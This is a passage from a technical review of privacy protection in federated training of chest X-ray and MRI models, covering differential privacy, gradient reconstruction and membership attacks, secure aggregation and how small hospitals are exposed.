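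At a hospital with one X-ray, the noise has a length of 4,700C, but FedAvg multiplies it by about 7 millionths, so only 0.03C reaches the shared model. The large hospitals together add about 2,700C. If the small hospital trained with ε = 1 instead of 6, its noise in the shared model would still be only 0.14C. Ziegler and colleagues used the same privacy budget for every hospital. A stricter budget for the smallest hospitals would have done almost no harm to the shared model, but only because these hospitals contribute almost nothing to it under either budget.

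### Why ResNet50 lost more

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that DenseNet121's densely connected layers make it more robust to noise. Its smaller size may also help. ResNet50 has more than three times as many parameters, so at the same noise multiplier its noise vector is about 1.8 times as long relative to the clipped gradient.

If model size is the problem, training fewer parameters should help. At ε = 10, training only the last layer gave ResNet50 an AUC of 0.871, slightly above the 0.861 from training everything except the normalisation layers. But the same change lowered DenseNet121's AUC from 0.925 to 0.707, so model size is at best an incomplete explanation.

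Two other ideas failed at ε = 10. The first was to clip each layer's gradient separately, which left both networks at an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing. The second was to let only 11 of the 36 hospitals take part in each round, so that each would use less of its privacy budget. This gave an AUC of 0.836 for DenseNet121 and 0.819 for ResNet50. Ziegler and colleagues think that small hospitals were picked often but couldn't contribute much. The small hospitals may also have made the model worse. If the server picks 11 hospitals at random, there is a 14% chance that it picks none of the five large ones, in which case the small hospitals have all the weight in the average and nothing dilutes their noise.

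### Reconstruction from noisy updates

Ziegler and colleagues repeated their reconstruction attack on a children's hospital with one X-ray. The table shows the mean PSNR in decibels:

| | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 6 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 10.98 | 6.58 | 6.50 | 6.46 | 6.41 |
| ResNet50 | 12.29 | 7.22 | 7.13 | 7.12 | 8.49 |

No visible part of the X-ray survived at any privacy budget. All the scores with noise are below what a plain grey rectangle would get, so the higher score for ResNet50 at ε = 1 doesn't mean that adding more noise increased leakage.

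The column without noise seems to be from the wrong attack. Ziegler and colleagues say that they attacked the models late in training, but the column's values, 10.98 and 12.29, and their standard deviations are identical to the first-round results. The late attack without noise reached 11.70 for DenseNet121 and 18.42 for ResNet50. If the private models were attacked late, the noise lowered ResNet50's score by about 11 decibels rather than 5. The mistake makes the defence look weaker than it was but doesn't affect the conclusion.

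They also tried to predict patients' sex from reconstructions made at ε = 10. The AUC was 0.49 for ResNet50 and 0.47 for DenseNet121, which is no better than guessing.

Even the weakest noise stopped this attack, so the experiment can't show how little noise would have been enough. It also doesn't test membership inference, where ε = 10 allows a success rate of up to 90%.

In *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) later found much weaker protection at the same ε. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on COVID-19 chest X-rays with a batch size of one and measured how similar the reconstructions were to the originals (SSIM). Without a defence, most reconstructions scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With two existing methods that add the same noise to every image, reconstructions scored 0.54 and 0.53 at ε = 10, so the methods hid almost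 nothing. At ε = 1, the scores fell to 0.08 and 0.09.

One possible reason is that Zheng and colleagues used the attack from Hatamizadeh's study, which uses the batch normalisation statistics as well as the gradient. DP-SGD adds noise only to the gradients, so it doesn't protect these statistics if hospitals send them. The two studies may also have used very different amounts of noise for the same ε. Although ε = 10 stopped reconstruction in Ziegler's simulation, it may not do so in real hospitals.

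### Newer results on CheXpert

Mokhtari and colleagues tested private training on the whole of CheXpert in one place, without a federation. Their models had to recognise five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. These are some of the AUCs:

| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, trained from random parameters | 0.769 | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.787 | 0.873 |
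| Wide-ResNet, first trained on everyday photographs | 0.785 | 0.794 | 0.810 | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| ScatterNet (fixed image filters) with a small trained network | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.797 | 0.807 |
| ViT-G/14, frozen, with a small trained network | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.823 |

ViT-G/14 is a large network already trained on about two billion captioned images from the internet. Mokhtari and colleagues left it unchanged and trained only two small layers on top. Adding noise for privacy then lowered its AUC by only 0.017, even at ε = 1. Wide-ResNet's AUC fell by 0.05 at ε = 8 and by 0.09 at ε = 1. However, Wide-ResNet had a higher AUC than ViT-G/14 without noise, so the best choice depends on how much privacy the hospitals want.

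Other teams have done better. The best private results that Mokhtari and colleagues list are 0.863 at ε = 1 and 0.892 at ε = 8, compared with 0.937 without noise. Private training on CheXpert can work well, but it still clearly lowers performance.

Results on everyday photographs are a poor guide to how much differential privacy reduces performance on medical images. Wide-ResNet classified 94.7% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly at ε = 1, while its AUC on CheXpert was 0.785. Several techniques that reliably help on CIFAR-10 had mixed effects on medical images. When Mokhtari and colleagues raised the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096, results improved in 80% of the CheXpert experiments, as expected, since the noise is divided by the batch size. But most of the small hospitals in a federation have fewer than 1,024 X-rays.

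Sinhal and colleagues tested noise in a federation of four simulated hospitals. Their method, DP-FedEPC, trains a ResNet-50 while the hospitals gradually add new findings to their labels. To keep the model from forgetting the earlier findings, it penalises changes to important parameters and stores summaries of past cases. The AUC over ten findings was:

| Noise multiplier | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
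|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.862 | not reported |
| 0.5 | 0.859 | 0.820 |
| 1.0 | 0.846 | 0.808 |

MIMIC-CXR contains X-rays from another American hospital, which the model never trained on. The losses on CheXpert, 0.003 and 0.016, are small. But Sinhal and colleagues describe ε only as roughly "in the single-digit range", which makes their results hard to compare with other studies.

They also used the same noise multiplier and batch size at all four hospitals. The largest has 40% of the patients and the smallest has 10%, so an X-ray at the smallest is about four times as likely to be in a batch. Equal noise therefore gives patients at the smallest hospital a weaker privacy guarantee. Ziegler and colleagues instead let the noise vary and kept ε about the same, which is fairer to patients at small hospitals, except that their δ is larger.

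### Rare findings and small groups of patients

Clipping and noise both make it harder to learn from rare cases. Suppose a batch has nine X-rays of a common kind, whose gradients each have length 0.5 and point in the same direction, and one of a rare kind, whose gradient has length 4 and points in the opposite direction. The rare gradient is long because the model still gets such cases wrong. Without clipping, the common gradients add up to 4.5, and the rare one offsets 4 of that. Clipping with C = 1 leaves the common gradients unchanged but shortens the rare one to 1, so it offsets only 1 of the 4.5.

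The noise then makes things worse because it is equally strong however many X-rays show a finding. The model can learn a pattern that appears in thousands of images despite the noise, but it may not learn one that appears in only twenty. The same applies to groups of patients who are rare in the data, such as children in a federation dominated by adults.

Ziegler and colleagues warn, citing earlier research, that differential privacy can hurt rare classes and underrepresented groups more than others. Their experiment can't show whether this happened. The model only separates normal from abnormal X-rays, so it could miss more cases of a rare disease without much change in the AUC. The children's hospitals have too few test images for a reliable answer, and Ziegler and colleagues leave open how the noise affected those hospitals.

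The newer studies don't settle this either. Mokhtari and colleagues average over five fairly common findings, and Sinhal and colleagues average over ten. If a model became useless for one finding out of ten, its average AUC could fall by only a few hundredths. Before hospitals use a private model, they should compare it with the version trained without noise for each finding and each age group, pooling test patients across hospitals where single hospitals have too few.

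### More noise for images that are easier to rebuild

Zheng and colleagues try to lose less accuracy by giving each image a different amount of noise. Before training, each hospital attacks its own images and measures how well it can rebuild them. An image with a high similarity score gets a smaller share of the privacy budget, which means more noise. Image i gets

εᵢ = ε · exp(−τRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−τRⱼ)

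where Rᵢ is the image's similarity score divided by the total for all the hospital's images, and τ sets how strongly the noise depends on it.

On the COVID-19 X-rays, this gave an accuracy of 0.59 at ε = 1, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for the two methods with equal noise. The reconstructions were also slightly less similar to the original images, with a similarity of 0.06. At ε = 10, accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.86 and 0.87, but the similarity was still 0.47.

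The method can't help a hospital with one X-ray, because the sum in the formula has only one term and the X-ray gets the whole budget, however easy it is to rebuild. At a very large hospital, every Rᵢ is close to zero, so all images get nearly the same share unless τ is huge. The method can make a real difference only at hospitals between these sizes.

The formal guarantee is also doubtful. The amount of noise depends on the private X-rays, so it can reveal something about them. For example, an unusually noisy update suggests that the hospital has images that are easy to rebuild. A complete proof would have to include this privacy loss, but Zheng and colleagues treat the budgets as if they were fixed in advance.

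### Noise without a formal guarantee

Some defences lack the guarantee of differential privacy and are designed only to defeat known attacks. In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025), each hospital runs a "shadow model", a generator that imitates an attacker, to find which parts of an image an attacker could rebuild. The hospital adds noise to those parts of the training image, but less in the areas that matter for the diagnosis, and trains on the noisy image.

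On chest X-rays, this lowered the PSNR of the reconstructions by 3.73 decibels and their SSIM by 0.2. The typical pixel error therefore grew by about half, but a reconstruction may still be recognisable, especially if it was good to begin with. The F1 score was less than 1% lower than with the best existing defences. This comparison leaves out how much those defences had already lowered the score.

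Jiang and colleagues increase the noise as training goes on, because attacks that use normalisation statistics get stronger in later rounds. OUTPOST, an earlier defence, instead reduces its protection over time, on the grounds that gradients shrink. Researchers still disagree about which rounds leak most, so either schedule could leave patients exposed in the riskier rounds. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee does not depend on which rounds leak most.

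Simpler defences change the gradient directly. Gradient sparsification, for example, sets the smallest entries to zero. Another defence is clipping without noise, which can shrink the gradient but doesn't change its direction. The attack that Ziegler and colleagues used compares only directions, so if a hospital with one X-ray takes one step and only clips its gradient, the attack works exactly as well as it would without clipping.

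An attacker may also know which defence a hospital uses. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack, GGL, that applies the hospital's defence to its own trial images before comparing gradients. GGL worked well against several defences. A hospital that relies on such a defence has to test it again whenever a better attack appears, and can't take back the updates it has already sent.

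## Secure aggregation and the pooling of small hospitals

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the hospitals' updates but none of the individual updates. A small hospital is an easy target mainly because the server can attack its update separately, and secure aggregation prevents that. The protocol barely reduces the model's accuracy, because the random numbers that hide the updates cancel out in the sum. But it doesn't hide the sum or the finished model, and both depend on patients' images.

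### How the masks cancel

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add up one parameter of their updates, with values 5, 2 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask: 37 for A and B, 81 for A and C, and 64 for B and C. One hospital in the pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. All results wrap around at 100, so 123 becomes 23 and −136 becomes 64.

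| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +37 +81 | 23 |
| B | 2 | −37 +64 | 29 |
| C | 9 | −81 −64 | 64 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 116, which becomes 16 |

Each number that the server receives is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing by itself. Bonawitz and others published the first practical version of secure aggregation, SecAgg, in 2017, according to *DisAgg* (2026). To mask a whole network, each pair agrees on one short secret and uses it to generate a different random number for every parameter.

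The masks don't cancel if a hospital drops out. If C's number never arrives, the other two add up to 52 instead of 7. In SecAgg, the remaining hospitals can help the server work out C's masks and remove them. But if C's number was only late, the server could then unmask it when it arrives. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each client also adds a private mask to prevent this.

The extra computation for secure aggregation is manageable for hospitals. In *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning*, Taiello, Cansiz and colleagues (2024) built two protocols into Fed-BioMed, an open-source system for medical research, and tested them on four medical datasets. The faster protocol, which uses pairwise masks, took less than 1% of the total time when hospitals trained on ordinary processors. With a network of 7.4 million parameters and a graphics processor, it took about 40% of the total time, but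 still under ten seconds. Accuracy changed by at most 2%.

### Dataset sizes and weights

FedAvg needs a weighted average, so each hospital in Taiello's system multiplies its model by its number of images before masking it. The server adds up the results and divides by the total number of images. With 8,000, 1,990 and 10 images, it receives

8,000 · wᴬ + 1,990 · wᴮ + 10 · wᶜ

and divides by 10,000. In ordinary FedAvg, every hospital tells the server its dataset size. With secure aggregation, the server needs only the total, and the hospitals can mask their sizes in the same way as their parameters. They only have to agree on an upper limit, so that the sum doesn't wrap around.

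The small weight now protects the small hospital, because the hospital applies the weight itself and the server receives only the sum of all the hospitals' weighted updates.

Very unequal dataset sizes leave less precision for the model's parameters, though. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so hospitals have to round their parameters. Taiello and colleagues used 32 bits for each number in the sum. By their formula, the dataset sizes in the 36-hospital simulation by Ziegler and colleagues would take up 15 of those bits, and adding up 36 hospitals would take up another 6. That leaves 11 bits, or 2,048 possible values per parameter. The change from a single training step on one X-ray could disappear in the rounding, which would protect the patient but make the hospital's participation pointless.

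### What the sum still reveals

In a federation of two, secure aggregation does not protect either hospital from the other, because each can subtract its own update from the total. With three hospitals, A and B can collude and subtract both of their updates, which leaves C's (16 − 5 − 2 = 9). In larger federations, all the other hospitals would have to collude to isolate one hospital's update completely, but a smaller group can still reduce the number of images that hide a patient's X-ray. If the five large hospitals in Ziegler's simulation shared their updates with the server, the rest of the sum would cover 1,209 images instead of 135,475.

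Anyone who has the finished model can test whether a particular record was in its training data. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) points out that secure aggregation alone doesn't limit what a released result reveals about a donor. Secure aggregation does make it harder to find out where the donor's data came from. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) explains that in a federation of pharmaceutical companies, a participant could learn that someone had trained on a particular record but not which company, as long as every company took part in every round.

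An attacker can also combine sums from several rounds. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) does this to infer information about individual clients, including whether they trained on a given record.

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) report in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* that even one round can reveal a lot. Their attacker knows two possible updates and tries to tell which one a client sent. The other clients' updates act as noise, but in a large model they hide the client's update poorly because every parameter gives the attacker a little information.

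In one of their examples, 20 other clients send updates whose entries are spread evenly between −½ and ½. If the two possible updates differ as much as they can in every parameter, then by Ngo's approximation an attacker who starts with even odds would be right 89% of the time with 10 parameters, 96% with 20 and 99% with 40. DenseNet121 has about 7 million parameters. Real updates differ much less than in this worst case, but the attack also worked in experiments with census records and handwritten digits. The analysis gives all clients equal weight, so it may overstate the risk to a hospital whose update has a tiny weight.

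These attacks work even if the server follows the protocol. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, show that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation however many clients take part. For example, it can send altered models to all hospitals except its target, making their updates practically empty, so that the sum contains only the target's update. Hospitals could detect this version of the attack by checking that they all received the same model.

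### How leakage falls as clients join

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured how much the sum of clients' updates reveals about one client's update. They split two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, at random into equal shares for 50 clients, and varied the number taking part from 2 to 50. They used a neural network to estimate the mutual information between the client's update and the sum, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

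Leakage fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of clients. Elkordy and colleagues report it as a percentage of all the information in the client's images. Converting the percentages into whole images makes them easier to compare:

| Images behind one update | Leakage with more than 20 clients | Equivalent in whole images |
|---|---|---|
| 32 digits, one step | below 2% | below 0.6 |
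| 32 photographs, one step | below 5% | below 1.6 |
| 1,200 digits, full pass | below 0.1% | below 1.2 |
| 1,000 photographs, full pass | below 0.1% | below 1.0 |

A leak of 0.1% can contain as much information as one whole photograph. This is less worrying for a client with 1,000 photographs, because the leaked information can be spread across all of them, but if a hospital has only one X-ray, everything that leaks is about one patient.

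The same applies to batch size. When clients raised it from 16 to 256, the share of photographs leaked fell from about 12% to below 1%. But 12% of 16 is 1.9 photographs and 1% of 256 is 2.6, so the number leaked per batch may hardly have changed.

Elkordy and colleagues also ran a gradient inversion attack on the summed gradients, using batches of 32 digit images in the first round. As more clients joined, the PSNR of the reconstructions fell at almost the same rate as the measured leakage.

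A theorem supports these results for clients that take one step per round. It limits the leakage in a round to

c · d / ((N − 1) · B) + (d / 2) · log(N / (N − 1))

Here B is the batch size, d is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and c is a constant. Going from 2 clients to 20 makes the first term 19 times smaller and the second about 14 times smaller. The limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

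The theorem assumes that all clients have equally large datasets drawn from the same distribution. It also requires conditions on the gradients that Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for networks with ReLU, the function that ResNet50 and DenseNet121 use between layers. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for Ziegler's hospitals.

The researchers repeated the measurements on heterogeneous data, using uneven labels (Dirichlet α of 1, 10 and 100) and characters written by 3,500 different people. Leakage still fell in every case as more clients joined. This is encouraging, but α = 1 is a fairly mild imbalance, and they didn't test a tiny client among very large ones.

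### Does a small hospital hide well among large ones?

Secure aggregation should hide a hospital's only X-ray well if the X-ray is ordinary and the server weights hospitals by size. Suppose every hospital in Ziegler's simulation takes one step on all its images, and all the images' gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other. The X-ray's gradient then has a cosine similarity of 0.003 with the sum the server receives. Without secure aggregation, the server receives the hospital's own update, which has a cosine similarity of 1 with that gradient.

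Equal weights would remove much of this protection. The same X-ray's gradient would have a similarity of 0.28 with the sum, about the same as if the hospital had put it in a batch of 13 images.

Unusual patients can stand out whatever weight each hospital gets. Suppose three adult hospitals send updates of (5, 0), (2, 0) and (9, 0), and a children's hospital sends (1, 3). The sum is (17, 3). If the second parameter changes only when a network trains on children's X-rays, the 3 comes entirely from the children's hospital, and adding a hundred more adult hospitals wouldn't hide it.

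Elkordy and colleagues describe a similar case but consider it very unlikely in practice. Three of them, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, later objected in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) that the earlier measure describes only average leakage and gives no worst-case guarantee. They prove that the sum can't provide differential privacy unless each record's gradient is a combination of the other records' gradients. Large networks rarely meet this condition. For example, the gradients of 135,475 images can cover at most 135,475 of DenseNet121's 7 million dimensions, so even an ordinary X-ray's gradient probably isn't a combination of the others.

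To exploit this, an attacker would need to know what the other hospitals' gradients look like, and secure aggregation makes that hard to find out. The practical risk is therefore greatest for patients who differ in an obvious way. In Ziegler's simulation, a child's X-ray is one of 1,154 from 14 children's hospitals. If only one children's hospital joined, with a single X-ray, that patient would be much more exposed.

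### The test on brain scans

Raggio and colleagues tested secure aggregation in their federation of four centres that turn MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. They used SecAgg+, a more efficient version of SecAgg, and repeated their membership inference attack:

| Centre | Patients | AUC with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.23 |
| B | 14 | 0.46 |
| C | 21 | 0.56 |
| D | 29 | 0.54 |

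Without secure aggregation, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. Adding it didn't noticeably reduce the quality of the synthetic scans, and the researchers measured no extra computing or communication overhead with four centres.

Raggio and colleagues describe all four results as near random, but an AUC of 0.23 is far below chance. Scans from outside the training data usually got higher membership scores than training scans, so an attacker who knew this could reverse the scores and reach an AUC of 0.77. With so few patients, the result could be due to chance, but it needs an explanation before anyone treats it as evidence of privacy.

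The attack also compares each centre's update with the others, so it was bound to do worse once the server no longer had those updates. Raggio and colleagues show that secure aggregation stops this attack, but they report no separate membership test of the finished model, so their results do not rule out inferring membership from the model.

### Minimum sizes

A federation could require a minimum number of training images. Some genetics projects follow a similar rule. Ellrott, Boutros and colleagues note in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that summary statistics can reveal individual counts, and that sites reduce this risk by removing low-frequency samples. In Ziegler's simulation, different minimums would have these effects:

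| Minimum training images | Hospitals excluded | Images excluded | Children's images remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 89 | 1,120 |
| 100 | 27 | 229 | 980 |
| 400 | 31 | 1,209 | 0 |

A minimum of 50 would protect the most exposed patients with almost no harm to the model. A minimum of 400 would still exclude less than 1% of the images, but it would exclude every child's X-ray. The federation should therefore check which kinds of patients a minimum would exclude, and count patients rather than images. A small hospital could also wait to share its X-rays until it has enough patients.

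### Pooling through a regional partner

Small hospitals could instead send their images to a regional partner they trust, such as a university hospital, which would join the federation on their behalf. If all 31 smaller hospitals in the simulation did this, the partner would train on 1,209 images. With batches of ten and the same noise per step, each patient would lose about a hundredth as much privacy over ten rounds as a patient at a hospital with one X-ray.

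Pooling can also help with rare diseases. Ellrott and colleagues warn that if each site sees a condition only once or twice, federated learning can't gather these cases into a larger set to correct the imbalance. A regional partner has the images, so it can combine the cases.

But the images have to leave the hospitals, which federated learning was supposed to avoid, and a break-in at the partner would expose all the images. The hospitals would also need a legal basis for the transfer. Ellrott and colleagues recommend that any federation have a written agreement setting out each party's role under data protection law and what happens if a patient or a hospital withdraws.

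Secure aggregation can achieve some of the same protection without moving images. If the 31 hospitals each take one step on all their images, the weighted sum of their gradients equals the gradient a partner would get from one step on the pooled images. But the partner could take many steps between rounds, while the separate hospitals would have to run secure aggregation after each step.

### Joining fewer rounds

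A hospital that joins fewer rounds gives an attacker fewer updates. It also needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee. For example, a hospital with one X-ray needs about a third as much noise if it joins one round instead of ten.

When Ziegler and colleagues sampled 11 of the 36 hospitals in each round, with none taking part in more than five of the ten rounds, the AUC at ε = 10 fell to 0.836 for DenseNet121 and 0.819 for ResNet50. Accuracy also deteriorated more after a few rounds, which they interpret as a sign of stronger overfitting at individual hospitals.

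With secure aggregation, random sampling may not improve privacy. Each hospital in this test would join about three rounds on average instead of ten. But by Elkordy's formula, a sum over 11 hospitals leaks about 3.5 times as much per round as a sum over 36, so the total leakage stays about the same.

It would probably be better for the large hospitals to join every round and the small ones to join only a few. Whenever a small hospital joined, the large ones would hide it and dilute its noise. However, the server would know when each small hospital joined. If a patient's X-ray became recognisable as a training image right after a round, that could point to the hospital that had just joined.

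### Adding noise to the sum

Differential privacy limits what the sum and the finished model reveal, which secure aggregation can't do. Secure aggregation reduces the noise that each hospital has to add. If the server receives individual updates, every update needs enough noise to protect its patients, but if it receives only the sum, each hospital can add only part of the noise needed.

Suppose the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 1.76C, where C is the clipping length. Each of the 36 hospitals can add independent noise of 1.76C/√36, or about 0.29C, to produce that total. If each hospital added the full 1.76C, the sum would have six times as much noise as necessary.

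Secure aggregation could remove the disadvantage of small hospitals. Suppose every hospital takes one step per round on all its images and sends the masked sum of its clipped gradients plus its share of the noise. Adding or removing one X-ray then changes the total by at most C, whichever hospital it comes from. After ten rounds, every X-ray has the same guarantee, ε = 6 with δ = 0.01. A hospital with one X-ray would otherwise need six times as much noise to achieve this. Averaged over 135,475 images, the noise in DenseNet121's gradient has a length of only about 0.03C. The drawback is that the model takes only ten steps in total, whereas the large hospitals in Ziegler's simulation took more than 2,600 in every round.

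Elkordy and colleagues measured leakage on handwritten digits when secure aggregation was combined with noise, which the server added after aggregation. With two clients, increasing the noise from ε = 5,000 (practically no protection) to ε = 5 reduced leakage from 0.234% to 0.056%. With 1,000 clients, the same change reduced it only from 0.046% to 0.034%. Hospital federations are usually closer in size to two clients than to 1,000, so they can't rely on the other participants to replace the noise.

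When hospitals share the noise, each one's privacy guarantee depends on the others. If half of them colluded with the server, they could subtract their own noise, leaving about 71% of the planned amount. If a malicious server isolated one hospital's update, that update would carry only the hospital's own share, a sixth of the noise needed to protect its patients. Adding a little extra noise can compensate for a few dishonest hospitals, but if secure aggregation fails, only a hospital that adds the full amount itself is still protected.
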